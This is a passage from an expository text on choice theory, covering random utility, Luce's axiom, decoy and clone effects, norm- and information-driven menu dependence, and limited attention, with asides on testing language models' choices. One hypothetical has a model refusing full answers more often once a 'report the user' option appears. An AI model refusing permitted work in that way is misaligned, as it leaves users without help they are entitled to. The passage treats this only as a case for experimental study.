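According to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026), Peter Fishburn demonstrated the problem in 1998, and Christopher Turansick identified in 2022 exactly which choice probabilities only one distribution can produce. Elchin Suleymanov showed in 2024 that whenever a random utility model fits, exactly one fitting distribution is "branching-independent", which means that once we know which options fill the top places, their order gives no information about the order of the rest.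 In the example, that distribution gives each of the four rankings a probability of one quarter. Branching independence is a convenient way to pick one distribution, but it is not evidence that the chooser uses that distribution.

### Several personas in one model

A language model might answer as a different character, or persona, from sample to sample. If each persona has a coherent ranking and the mixture of personas is fixed, the model as a whole satisfies regularity however much the personas disagree, because a fixed mixture of rankings is a random utility model. Each persona's own choices can also be random. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) proves that K(x, D) for a mixture is the weighted average of its components' values, so if every component satisfies the Block–Marschak inequalities, the mixture does too.

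A mixture of choosers who each satisfy Luce's axiom can violate it. The commuter might drive on half of all days and take a bus on the other half, ignoring its colour. Each pattern keeps fixed ratios between the options it uses, but adding a bus of a second colour changes the overall ratio of car trips to trips on the first bus.

Regularity can fail if the menu changes the mixture. Suppose a model answers half the time as a helpful persona that ranks a full answer above a refusal, and half the time as a cautious persona with the opposite ranking. An experimenter then adds a third option, reporting the user, which both personas rank last. If the mixture stayed fixed, full answers and refusals would each stay at 50 percent. But if the mention of reporting makes the model answer as the cautious persona 70 percent of the time, refusals rise from 50 to 70 percent, which violates regularity even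 though each answer still comes from a coherent ranking.

The mixture can also change without violating regularity. Suppose the experimenter adds the option of asking for clarification, and the cautious persona ranks it first. If that persona again appears 70 percent of the time, the model asks for clarification 70 percent of the time and answers in full the other 30 percent. Both original options have become less likely, which regularity allows. So although a violation rules out a fixed mixture of rankings, passing the test doesn't establish that the model has one.

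### What adding a clone should do

Debreu's objection suggests a cleaner experiment, which is to add a clone of an existing option. Suppose the chooser picks a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p, and we add a clone of a with the same weight. Luce's axiom then predicts:

- a and its clone: p / (1 + p) each
- b: (1 − p) / (1 + p)

If two options split choices evenly, adding a clone of one would give each of the three a third. The prediction becomes stranger with more clones. If the chooser picks an option 10 percent of the time against b, listing that option nine times would raise its combined share to half.

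In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a different rule, called *elimination by aspects*. Each option has a set of features, or aspects, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser draws an aspect with probability proportional to its weight, eliminates every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left. Aspects that all the remaining options share do not affect the choice.

To apply this to the buses, give the car one aspect of weight 1. Each bus has a shared "bus" aspect of weight 1 − ε and a colour of its own with weight ε. On the full menu the weights add up to 2 + ε, which gives:

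- car: 1 / (2 + ε)
- each bus: (1 + ε) / (2(2 + ε))

If the colours have no weight, ε is 0, so the car gets a half and each bus gets a quarter, with the tie between the buses settled at random. If the buses have nothing in common, ε is 1 and every option gets a third, as Luce's axiom predicts. Elimination by aspects therefore covers every case from an exact clone to a separate option. It also satisfies regularity, because drawing the aspects in a random order amounts to drawing a ranking of the options, and the order need not depend on the menu.

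More generally, suppose a random utility model always ranks a and its clone next to each other. Then b beats both of them exactly when it beats a, so adding the clone doesn't change b's share. But under Luce's axiom, the clone behaves like a new option. When the three options have equal shares, b ranks between a and its clone in a third of all draws.

If adding a clone of a makes b more likely to be chosen, regularity fails. Huber and colleagues repeat an example by Ruth Corbin and Anthony Marley in which this would make sense. A woman in a small town is choosing between two hats, and she doesn't want one that somebody else could also buy. If the shop displays a duplicate of one hat, she becomes more likely to buy the other. A later section describes a clone experiment on a commercial decision model, whose results can be compared with these predictions.

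### Context effects in people

Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied three effects of added options on people's choices.

| Effect | What the added option does | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Takes a disproportionate share from the option it resembles | Luce's axiom |
| Attraction | As a decoy, helps the option that is clearly better than it | Luce's axiom, and regularity if that option's share of all choices rises |
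| Compromise | Helps an option by making it the middle one | Luce's axiom, and regularity under the same condition |

A group of people with different rankings is a fixed mixture of rankings. If experimenters assign people to menus at random, the group's choices should satisfy regularity, apart from sampling error. A violation in group data therefore counts against fixed rankings, even when those rankings can differ from person to person.

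The red bus/blue bus example shows the similarity effect, which random utility models can accommodate. Huber and colleagues give a hypothetical case that is close to the compromise effect. A shop sells camel hair jackets at $100 and $150, but the $150 jacket isn't selling. The owner adds a $250 jacket, which nobody buys, and sales of the $150 jacket go up. If the proportion of customers who choose the $150 jacket rises, no random utility model can fit their choices.

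Huber and colleagues tested the attraction effect by asking 153 business students to choose cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, each described by two attributes. One beer, the target, cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50. Its competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A typical decoy also cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40, so it was worse than the target but cheaper than the competitor.

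In comparisons between groups, adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 cases. Decoys that extended the range of the target's weaker attribute, as the beer with a rating of 40 did, added 13 points. Decoys that added a level to the target's stronger attribute, such as a $2.20 beer with a rating of 50, added only 4. The effect was much weaker among 93 students who chose again two weeks later without the decoys. Their share for the target was 56 percent with a decoy and 53 percent without one, which Huber and colleagues explain by students repeating their earlier answers. The students picked the decoy itself about 2 percent of the time.

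Elimination by aspects cannot explain the decoy effect. In this model, the chooser never picks the decoy because it has no aspect that the target lacks, so adding it does not change the odds of choosing the target over the competitor. The decoy effect also contradicts the similarity effect, since the decoy usually resembles the target more than the competitor does, yet it makes the target more likely to be chosen.

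Later attempts to reproduce the effect had mixed results. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number, and found no attraction effect in any of them. In one study, people sampled cherry and grape Kool-Aid. Adding a diluted grape drink reduced the share of people choosing normal grape from 53 to 39 percent, although the drop was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Regularity allows grape to lose share, but if fewer than 14 percent of people chose the diluted drink, cherry must have gained share, which would violate regularity in the opposite direction from the usual effect.

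The same researchers then varied only the format. When they gave the chance of winning a gamble as a number, a decoy raised the target's share from 14 to 28 percent in one study and from 21 to 37 percent in another. When they showed the chance as the shaded part of a wheel, the share barely changed (from 24 to 26 percent and from 34 to 35 percent). *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024) reports that Yang and Lynn tested 91 scenarios in 2014 and found a significant attraction effect in 12 percent of them, and in 24 percent of the purely numerical ones. The human effect seems real but dependent on format. A text prompt that lists numerical attributes resembles the format in which the effect is strongest, which matters for the decoy experiments on language models covered in a later section.

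*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) proposes another explanation for the failures: many decoys were not clearly worse than the target while avoiding being clearly worse than the competitor too. In its experiments with star shapes, participants judged which shape would need less extra sand to become a square. When they compared two shapes at a time, they recognised the decoy as worse more reliably when it was paired with the target than with the competitor. When 42 people then chose among all three shapes, the target got 53.7 percent of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor. With rectangles, where the difference between the pairs was weaker, the target's share among 68 people was 50.0 percent. The paper also cites a 2021 experiment with films that found no effect, even though it met the conditions that earlier researchers had considered necessary.

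The star experiment tests Luce's axiom rather than regularity. It compares a menu whose decoy favours one shape with a menu whose decoy favours the other, and it leaves choices of the decoy out of the percentage. Suppose a and b are chosen equally often as a pair, and adding a decoy that favours a changes the shares to 50 percent for a, 45 percent for b and 5 percent for the decoy. Among choices of a or b, a's share has risen to 52.6 percent, but its share of all choices is still 50 percent, so regularity holds. Testing regularity requires offering the pair with and without a decoy, and calculating shares of *all* choices on both menus.

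Kato and colleagues tested decoys on a Japanese platform where fans pay for monthly subscriptions to creators' work. Among creators with two plans, they randomly chose some to receive emails encouraging them to add a decoy, a more expensive plan with no extra benefits. Of the 3,952 creators analyzed, 4.4 percent of those emailed added a decoy, compared with 0.9 percent of the others. The estimated effect on sales was clearly significant only for creators in the middle half of the sales distribution (p = 0.005) and fell just short of significance overall (p = 0.054).

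The size of this effect is hard to believe. Kato and colleagues describe it as a gain of about 5.7 percent, but their estimate is 5.75 on the natural logarithm of sales, which taken literally is a rise of more than 300-fold. The extra sales also came from an increase in supporters, which does not by itself show how customers divide between plans. The higher average spending of new subscribers to the two original plans is better evidence, since it fits a shift towards the target, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.049) and again appeared only in the middle group.

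### Testing random utility on limited data

Observed frequencies can break regularity by chance. Dohmen and Gerasimou gave 308 people 15 menus of lotteries five times each, and in the raw frequencies only 27 percent of participants satisfied regularity. But someone who picks an option with probability one half from both a small and a large menu will, over five repetitions of each, pick it more often from the large menu about 38 percent of the time, and the experiment contained 20 pairs of menus where this could happen. Participants' behaviour also changed during the experiment. The proportion who violated contraction consistency within a round fell from 62 percent in the first round to 33 percent in the last, without any feedback, so pooling the five rounds mixes earlier and later behaviour.

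The Block–Marschak inequalities need choice probabilities from every menu, which an experiment may not have. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition that works with whichever menus are available. For any list of picks, such as "a from {a, b, d}" and "b from {a, b}", with repeats allowed, the probabilities of the picks must not add up to more than the largest number of them that are consistent with a single ranking.

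In the earlier example, those two picks have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50. One requires a to rank above b and the other requires b to rank above a, so no ranking is consistent with both. The limit is therefore 1, and the total of 1.10 exceeds it. Cycles can also violate the condition when the data contain only pairs. If a chooser picks x over y, y over z and z over x with probability 0.8 each, the total is 2.4, which exceeds the limit of 2 because no ranking is consistent with all three picks.

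Every random utility model meets the condition, because an average over rankings can't exceed what the best ranking achieves. Stoye (2018) proves the converse in a single paragraph in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*. But when some menus are missing, the condition generally involves an infinite number of inequalities, many of them redundant (*Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives*, 2023).

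Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye developed a statistical test that avoids checking the inequalities one by one. Each ranking predicts a list of zeros and ones, with an entry for every option on every menu in the experiment, and a random utility model predicts a weighted average of these lists. The test finds the weighted average closest to the observed frequencies, then repeatedly resamples the data to assess whether the remaining distance is larger than chance would produce. The calculation quickly becomes demanding as the number of options grows, because four options have 24 rankings and ten have 3,628,800.

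## Norms and information that make a menu-dependent choice reasonable

A test of Property α or of regularity can show that the menu affected a choice, but not that the chooser did anything wrong. The polite guest who leaves the last apple is an example. Sen concluded from such cases that the idea of internal consistency of choice is "essentially confused".

His argument depends on a difference between choices and statements. "The door is open" and "the door is shut" contradict each other whatever the speaker wants. But a person can take x from {x, y} and also take y from {x, y, z}. These choices conflict only if we add a premise about the person's aims, for example that he wants the best of x, y and z and cares about nothing else.

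Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, find that premise in the way an observer describes the options. An observer who lists the options as "apple" and "nothing" has already assumed that the guest cares only about what he eats. If the guest then violates α, either his choices are incoherent given his goals or the description leaves out something he cares about, and the choices alone don't show which. Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that economists need to know a person's goals even if, as they often say, they judge only whether choices fit those goals and not whether the goals are sensible.

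### Four reasonable violations

Three of the best-known examples come from Sen. The restaurant example is older, from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 book *Games and Decisions*.

| Example | Choice from two options | Choice from three options |
|---|---|---|
| Last apple | Nothing, from {nothing, apple} | An apple, from {nothing, apple, another apple} |
| Invitation | Tea, from {tea, stay home} | Stay home, from {tea, cocaine, stay home} |
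| Cake | Small slice, from {medium, small} | Medium slice, from {large, medium, small} |
| Dinner | Chicken, from {steak, chicken} | Steak, from {steak, chicken, frog's legs} |

In every row, the chooser takes something from the larger menu that it refused from the smaller one, so all four examples violate α and therefore the weak axiom.

They also violate γ if we fill in the missing pairs in the obvious way. The guest takes nothing when either apple is the only one left, so γ would require him to take nothing when both are there. The invited visitor would presumably pick tea over cocaine, the cake eater takes the small slice when the other is large, and the restaurant customer would rather have chicken than frog's legs. Yet none of them chooses that option when all three are available. All four cases satisfy property β.

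The guest would like to eat the apple but thinks it is rude to take the last one. If there are two apples, the guest can take one and leave the other for somebody else.

A visitor has accepted an invitation to tea at a distant acquaintance's house. When the acquaintance mentions that there will also be cocaine, the visitor learns something about the host and decides to stay home. Sen called this the "epistemic value" of a menu. It is an example of menu information, which is what a chooser can learn about the other options from the presence or absence of one.

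The restaurant customer also learns from the menu, but he gets good news. He likes steak but doesn't trust an ordinary restaurant to cook it properly. In his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs, so when he hears that they are available, he orders the steak.

A guest at a college tea party always takes the second-largest slice of cake because he wants plenty of cake without looking greedy. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) compares him with restaurant customers who order the second-cheapest wine. An observer who saw only how each chosen item ranked would find the same pattern in both cases. But the wine drinker may not care about appearances, and may simply suspect that the cheapest bottle is undrinkable.

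### Norms, information and the value of having a choice

Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose separating the two kinds of reason by asking whether we can state what the chooser cares about without mentioning the menu. In the dinner example, the customer wants a "well-cooked steak", which we can describe without mentioning a menu, so his standard stays fixed and only his beliefs change. "Not the last fruit of its kind" makes no sense without a menu, so that standard depends on what is available.

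Suppose, using invented numbers, that the customer values a good steak at 10, chicken at 6 and a bad steak at 0. If he thinks the steak will be good with probability p, ordering it is worth 10p on average, so he should order it when p is above 0.6. In an unfamiliar restaurant he might put p at 0.4, which makes steak worth 4, so he orders chicken. If seeing frog's legs on the menu raises p to 0.8, steak is worth 8 and he orders it instead, even though he values each meal the same as before.

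Bossert and Suzumura analyse the invitation similarly, but without probabilities. The visitor ranks four possible consequences, from best to worst:

1. tea in a house that is free of cocaine
2. staying home
3. tea in a house where people take cocaine
4. taking cocaine

When the host offers only tea, accepting might lead to the best consequence or the third-best, and the visitor takes the chance. When the host also offers cocaine, accepting tea can lead only to the third-best, which is worse than staying home. A single ranking of consequences explains both choices, but no single ranking of the options "tea", "cocaine" and "stay home" does.

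An option's merits can depend on what else was possible even when no rule forbids it. In another of Luce and Raiffa's examples, an arbitrator divides a benefit between two people and considers how far each falls short of the most that person could have received. Suppose there are 10 units to divide and either person could get all of them. The arbitrator gives each 5, so each falls short by 5. Now suppose a new restriction limits the first person to at most 5. The even split would give her the most she could receive but still leave the second person 5 short. An arbitrator who wants equal shortfalls would switch to 2.5 and 7.5, which leaves each of them 2.5 short. This violates α, because the even split was chosen from the larger menu and remains available on the smaller one.

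A chooser may also value having the choice. Sen describes a country where several newspapers are available and a reader picks the government's own. The government then bans the others, and the reader stops buying a newspaper. If "no newspaper" is an option on both menus, the reader accepts the government paper from the large menu and refuses it from the small one, in violation of α. Manners have nothing to do with it, and the paper may be exactly as good as before. The reader objects to how the menu came about and refuses to go along with it. (A reader who stopped because the ban made him doubt the paper's accuracy would be responding to information instead.)

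Giving the chooser more information can remove menu dependence that comes from learning from the menu, but not menu dependence that comes from a norm. A customer who already knows that the restaurant is excellent has no reason to react to frog's legs on the menu, whereas a polite guest who knows everything about the apple will still leave it. A later section uses this difference to design experiments.

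### Culmination and comprehensive outcomes

In his later work, Sen included the process of choosing in the description of an outcome. A *culmination outcome* is only what the chooser ends up with, such as an apple. A *comprehensive outcome* also includes how the chooser got it, such as by taking the last one from a shared plate.

Jullien (2013), in *Intentional apple-choice behaviors*, extends the apple story to show how much the longer description can matter. A dinner guest called Mike faces four situations:

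- There are two apples on the plate, and he takes one.
- The host hands him the last apple, and he accepts it.
- The last apple is on the plate and nobody offers it to him, so he takes nothing.
- The drunkest guest hands him the last apple while loudly mocking good manners, and he declines.

The last three situations have the same menu of culmination outcomes, {apple, nothing}. Mike takes the apple in one and refuses it in the other two, so an observer who recorded only what he ended up with might conclude that he was indifferent or erratic. The comprehensive descriptions make sense of all four choices, because it is polite to take an apple the host offers but not to grab the last one.

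Two of Mike's choices differ even though the menu is the same. Comprehensive outcomes therefore cover more than menu dependence, and can include who made the offer, who is watching, and how accepting would affect the chooser's reputation.

### Adding a norm to the standard theory

Bossert and Suzumura take a different approach. They leave the options as they are and add a list of prohibitions. A norm is a set N of pairs (S, w), where each pair means that the chooser may not take option w from menu S. The permitted options on S are:

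A(S) = {x in S : (S, x) is not in N}

Every menu must have at least one permitted option. A choice function C is *norm-conditionally rationalisable* if there is a relation R, read as "at least as good as", such that for every menu S:

C(S) = {x in A(S) : x R y for every y in A(S)}

An agent that follows a norm chooses the best of the options the norm permits. If the norm prohibits nothing, this is the usual rule of choosing the best available option.

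In the apple example, let x be taking nothing, and let y and z be the two apples. The norm contains ({x, y}, y) and ({x, z}, z), because in both cases the guest would take the last apple. Suppose he likes the two apples equally and prefers either to nothing.

| Menu | Permitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x | x |
| {x, z} | x | x |
| {y, z} | y and z | y and z |
| {x, y, z} | x, y and z | y and z |

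Bossert and Suzumura adjust revealed preference to account for norms. Accepting an option reveals that it is at least as good as another only if the norm also permitted the other option on that menu. Taking nothing from {x, y} therefore does not reveal that the guest prefers nothing to an apple, because he wasn't free to take the apple. They prove that, for a given norm, a complete, transitive ranking fits the choices exactly when the choices meet one condition. If chains of these comparisons rank a permitted option at least as high as each of the other permitted options on the menu, the chooser must accept it.

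Sen proposed a similar procedure in 1997. A person first narrows the menu to the options he considers permissible, then picks one that he doesn't rank below any of the others. The second step works even if he hasn't ranked some of those options against each other.

Prohibitions are a rather rigid way to represent manners. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine a guest who leaves the last pear but takes the last mango, because he loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years. He cares about the norm, but not above everything else. If a mango is worth 10 to him, a pear 3 and the embarrassment of taking the last fruit −5, taking the last mango is worth 5 and taking the last pear −2. Comprehensive outcomes handle this easily because they include rudeness as one feature among others. A list of prohibitions could permit the last mango and forbid the last pear, but it would then describe this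 guest's tastes rather than the norm.

### How the repair can explain too much

If we describe every option together with the menu it came from, "y from S" and "y from T" are different options, and no two menus have an option in common. Property α and the weak axiom only restrict choices across menus that share options, so violating them becomes logically impossible, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues show. A ranking that fits the choices is also easy to construct. Within each menu, we rank the accepted options equally and above the refused ones, and then we place the menus one above another in any order.

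In a passage that Jullien quotes, Sen also says that redefining alternatives according to the menu would be "quite hopeless" for judging consistency between menus.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives an example of the damage. Herb wants only a good return on his investment, but he has strange feelings about particular pairings. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. If we treat "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different options, the cycle turns into a ranking:

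1. Fiat when the alternative is Renault
2. Renault
3. Volkswagen
4. Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen

The same trick works on any cycle, whatever the options are.

An unrestricted list of prohibitions is just as permissive. For any choice function, the list can prohibit on each menu every option that the chooser refuses there, so that the permitted options are exactly the accepted ones. If we also assume that the chooser considers all options equally good, Bossert and Suzumura's formula reproduces every choice. For Morgenbesser's diner, the norm would forbid blueberry when the menu is apple and blueberry, and forbid apple and cherry when all three pies are available.

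The problem is worse when the chooser accepts only one option from each menu, because the norms then permit only that option and every ranking fits. The diner could love apple pie or hate it, and the norms would explain his behaviour equally well. Bossert and Suzumura place no restriction on where the norms come from. They say they don't endorse arbitrary norms, but their formalism doesn't exclude them.

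Bhattacharyya and colleagues' own framework allows a position between the original theory and the empty one. It treats "y from S" and "y from T" as the same option unless they differ in a feature that matters to the chooser. For the guest, that feature might be whether the fruit is the last of its kind. The guest then ranks "apple, with another one left" above "nothing", and "nothing" above "last apple", and this ranking applies to every fruit tray the guest might see. But the framework doesn't specify which features matter. If no difference between menus matters, it reduces to the original theory, and if every difference does, it reduces to the empty one.

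### Requiring a good reason for the difference

The philosopher John Broome proposed limiting redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He uses the example of Maurice to illustrate the problem. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down a climb in order to stay home, though cultured to turn it down for Rome.

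Maurice's preferences form a cycle like Herb's. Broome's principle lets us split "home" into "home, having refused the mountains" and "home, having refused Rome" if cowardice makes the first one worse. We may not split "Fiat" in the same way, because the brand of the shares Herb rejected gives him no reason to prefer one Fiat outcome to the other. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) describes a second version of Broome's limit, which lets us distinguish the two outcomes but requires the chooser to be indifferent between them when the difference provides no reason for a preference. Herb's preferences would be irrational under either version.

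It is hard to decide what counts as a reason. Filipović discusses a variation in which Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. We can't tell whether this feeling justifies treating staying home after refusing to climb as a different outcome from staying home when climbing wasn't an option, unless we already know whether it is rational for Maurice to care about the feeling. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of certain pairings should not count too.

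Broome's limit is also a problem for anyone trying to discover what a trained model pursues. Broome asks what it would be *rational* to care about, but a developer wants to know what the model *does* care about. A model might reliably avoid the longest option on every menu, for no reason that we would recognise as good. Under Broome's principle, we could not describe its options by their relative length, so we would record a violation even though the model had a stable, if peculiar, goal.

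James Dreier suggested in 1996 that we should ask the chooser instead. Maurice's redescribed ranking puts "home, having refused Rome" above mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying home when mountaineering is on offer means refusing mountaineering. But he can imagine it and say which he would prefer. If he really cares about cowardice, he should prefer home when staying there isn't cowardly.

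Mamou objects that the answer can mislead in both directions. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle for a different reason. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more. But when the choice is between Rome and home, she stays home because of homesickness. She may well still prefer mountaineering to "home, having refused Rome". She would then fail the test even though her explanation is about as good as Maurice's. A third character with the same homesickness happens to give the answer Dreier wants, but Mamou thinks this answer does not identify what causes her cycle. Filipović adds that Herb could have all the required hypothetical preferences and still seem irrational.

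Mamou thinks the observer should start with a description that includes everything relevant to the chooser, and leave the question of which descriptions are legitimate to a separate theory. Filipović replies that everything about Herb's pairings is relevant to Herb, so Herb passes under this rule too.

### Fixing the norm in advance

A more practical limit is to state the norm before looking at the choices. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that, in Bossert and Suzumura's model, the chooser must then make the same choice from any two menus with the same permitted options.

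Suppose we say in advance that the guest never takes the last fruit of any kind. This norm allows him to take an apple or nothing, both from a tray with two apples and one pear and from a tray with only two apples. If he takes nothing from the first tray and an apple from the second, the norm cannot explain his behaviour, whether or not he prefers an apple to nothing. If we instead compiled a list of prohibitions after seeing his choices, it could never fail in this way, because we could always add another.

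The norm must also be specified correctly. In 1996 Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner proposed a rule for choosers like the cake eater, under which the chooser picks the second-best option in a ranking, or the best options if several tie for best. Bossert and Suzumura object that, under this rule, a guest who prefers apples and is offered an apple and an orange would have to take the orange out of politeness, even though everyone else at the table might prefer oranges. Taking the second-largest slice of cake is polite because everybody can see which slice is largest. A norm based on the chooser's private ranking leaves this out, even though it fits the cake data perfectly.

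A formula can also restrict the permitted options, as in the "justification model" of *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023). The chooser has a private preference and a fixed set of other rankings that can serve as justifications. It may choose only an option that ranks first among the menu's options in at least one of those rankings, and it picks the one it privately likes best from those that qualify.

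This is far more disciplined than an arbitrary list, yet it can still get the chooser's preference backwards. Consider the apple choices again, and suppose there are two justifying rankings:

- first apple, nothing, second apple
- second apple, nothing, first apple

When only one apple is available, one ranking justifies taking it and the other justifies taking nothing. When both apples are available, each ranking puts an apple first, so neither justifies taking nothing. A guest who privately prefers nothing to either apple, and likes the apples equally, will take nothing when there is one apple and accept either when there are two. The polite guest who wants an apple makes the same choices on all four menus. We can't tell from the choices alone whether the guest is suppressing a desire for fruit or eating fruit he doesn't want because he can't justify refusing it.

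### Counting the rankings

Kalai and colleagues look for a limit that requires no knowledge of the chooser's reasons. They consider choosers who take exactly one option from each menu, and ask for the smallest number of rankings such that every choice is the best on its menu according to at least one of them. This demands less than the path-independent case, where the chooser accepts the top option of every ranking. An ordinary rational chooser needs one ranking, and the explanation becomes less meaningful as the number of rankings needed grows.

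With N options, we can explain any pattern of choices using N rankings, each with a different option first, because every choice is best according to the ranking that puts it first. N − 1 rankings are also enough. To show this, we can pick some option b that the chooser doesn't take from the full menu, and for every other option, make a ranking that puts that option first and b second. If the chooser takes anything other than b, the ranking that puts it first explains the choice. If the chooser takes b, the menu must be missing some other option, and b is the best one left in the ranking that puts the missing option first.

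Kalai and colleagues also prove that the proportion of choice functions that can be explained with fewer than N − 1 orderings tends to zero as the number of options, N, grows. A low count is therefore informative, because a chooser who picked at random from a long list of options would be very unlikely to have one.

The restaurant customer needs only two rankings however long the menu is, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. Kalai and colleagues also describe a chooser who does the most moral thing unless that would harm his own interests too much, in which case he does what suits him best. He too needs at most two rankings. A recruiter who takes the best candidate from whichever field has the most applicants needs one ranking per field.

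Always choosing the second-best option requires log₂ N rankings, rounded up. With four slices of cake, numbered from the largest (1) to the smallest (4), two are enough:

- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 3, 4, 1, 2

For example, the first ranking correctly picks slice 2 from slices 1, 2 and 4, and the second picks slice 3 from slices 1, 3 and 4. Each time the number of slices doubles, we need one more ranking. The existing rankings cover menus where the two largest slices come from the same half of the list. The new one puts the half with the smaller slices first, and covers menus with exactly one slice from the other half. Eight slices need three rankings and a thousand need ten.

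Yet one taste and one worry about seeming greedy explain the cake eater better than ten rankings of a thousand slices do. Counting rankings is even more misleading for a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left–right scale. Kalai and colleagues show that explaining this simple habit takes more than N − 6√N rankings for N candidates. With 10,000 candidates, that is more than 9,400, close to the maximum.

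A low count of rankings can also mislead. Suppose a chooser has ten options in a fixed order and tosses a coin for each of the 1,013 menus, taking the highest option on heads and the lowest on tails. The order and its reverse explain every choice, so the count is at most two, the same as for the restaurant customer. But the two rankings barely help us predict the choice from the next menu, because we don't know which one will apply.

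Kalai and colleagues concede that the dinner explanation appeals to us partly because we can easily describe when each ranking applies, and that their count does not capture that ease. They also agree with Sen that if we know the chooser has a motive that our description leaves out, such as a concern about greed, we should correct the description even if the count is low. They intend the count mainly for cases where an observer knows only the chooser's choices.

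### Explanations that can fail

Bhattacharyya and colleagues doubt that an observer can ever be certain that a chooser is incoherent, because the concerns it might have are endless. But they also reject the assumption that a hidden concern must explain every violation. An observer can call the choices incoherent only by assuming that the description of the options includes everything that matters to the chooser.

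A workable standard for experiments is that we can state the explanation for a menu-dependent choice before we see the data, and that it predicts choices from menus the chooser has not yet faced. An observer who thinks of a new explanation after seeing an odd result has to test it on new menus.

Herb's feelings about Fiat and Volkswagen fail this standard because we can't infer anything from them about Toyota. We could write down his three pairings in advance and watch him repeat them, but we would need a new entry for each new company. Maurice's explanation does better because it extends to other activities. If staying home to avoid mountaineering is cowardly, staying home to avoid skydiving should be too, so he should be reluctant to stay home in either case. Similarly, if only good restaurants serve fried snails, the restaurant customer should react to them as he did to frog's legs, but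 he should not react that way to a second kind of chicken. An unrestricted list of prohibitions fails completely, because even after we have seen choices from 1,012 of the 1,013 menus that ten options allow, it is compatible with any choice from the last one.

This standard doesn't require the goal to be good. The model that avoids the longest option passes if it keeps doing so with new options of different lengths. An explanation that passes may not be the only one possible, as the two accounts of the apple choices show.

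The hypothetical model that refused more often once "report the user" appeared on the menu may have done so because the new option made a cautious persona more likely, as suggested earlier, or because the model treated the option as a sign that the request was suspicious. If the second explanation is right, adding "alert the security team" should also raise refusals, adding "suggest further reading" should not, and the effect should shrink if the prompt already says that someone has checked the user's identity and purpose. If refusals rise only when the menu contains the exact words "report the user", we should reject the second explanation.

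## Limited attention, shortlists and misread menus

The polite guest and the restaurant customer both know every option on the menu, but some choosers don't. A shopper may look at only the first page of search results, and an AI assistant may misunderstand which options a user has in mind. Such a chooser can have one complete, transitive ranking and still violate contraction consistency, because the options it compares differ from the options on the menu.

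Economists have several models of how this happens. Each assumes something different about how the chooser handles the menu, and that assumption determines what a reversal implies about the ranking. Two of the models can fit the same choices but imply opposite rankings.

### Satisficing

In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that people often settle for an option that is good enough instead of finding the best one, which he called satisficing. In symbols, each option x has a utility f(x), each menu A has a threshold θ(A), and the chooser accepts whatever reaches the threshold:

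C(A) = {x in A : f(x) ≥ θ(A)}

The threshold never exceeds the highest utility on the menu, so the chooser always accepts something.

Tyson derives the thresholds from a limit on perception. The chooser has fixed preferences but doesn't notice all of them, and it notices fewer on larger menus. If it notices that z is better than x on one menu, it also notices this on every smaller menu that contains both. In Tyson's example, options w, x, y and z have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. Some of the menus are:

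| Menu | Threshold | Options the chooser accepts |
|---|---|---|
| {w, x, y, z} | 1 | x, y and z |
| {x, y, z} | 3 | z |
| {x, y} | 1 | x and y |
| {x, z} | 3 | z |

When the chooser has all four options, it notices only that w is worse than the rest. When w is removed, it notices that z is better than x and y, and refuses them. It accepts x from the larger menu but refuses it from the smaller one, which violates α even though no utility has changed.

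Tyson proves that choices fit this model exactly when they satisfy β(+) and the strict choices from pairs contain no cycle. When the menu grows, the threshold must therefore stay the same, fall, or rise above everything on the old menu. It cannot exclude some previously accepted options and keep others.

A strict choice from a pair reveals a real preference, so we can infer that z is better than x. But we can't rank x against y. The chooser accepts both or neither from every menu that contains them, so the choices would fit equally well if we swapped their utilities.

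Satisficing explains fewer reversals than its reputation suggests. If the chooser accepts exactly one option from every menu, β(+) is equivalent to α, so satisficing can't produce a violation of α. β(+) also implies γ, so satisficing can't explain the tea invitation or the other examples in the last section, which violate γ. Tyson notes that a version of the invitation breaks his assumption, because the visitor sees a reason to stay home only after the menu has grown.

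### Overlooked options

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, study a chooser who picks the best of the options it considers. If we put no limits on what it considers, any ranking fits any choices, since it may have overlooked everything except the option it took. They therefore add one condition. If Γ(S) is the set of options the chooser considers on menu S, then

if x is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S without x) = Γ(S).

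Removing an option that the chooser has overlooked doesn't change which options they consider. This holds for someone who looks only at the three cheapest suppliers. It also holds for someone who weighs the effort of inspecting each option against the likely benefit, unless the menu itself carries information.

Suppose a commuter can drive to work by route A, B or C, and roadworks sometimes close one of them:

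| Open routes | Route taken |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | A |
| A and B | A |
| B and C | B |
| A and C | C |

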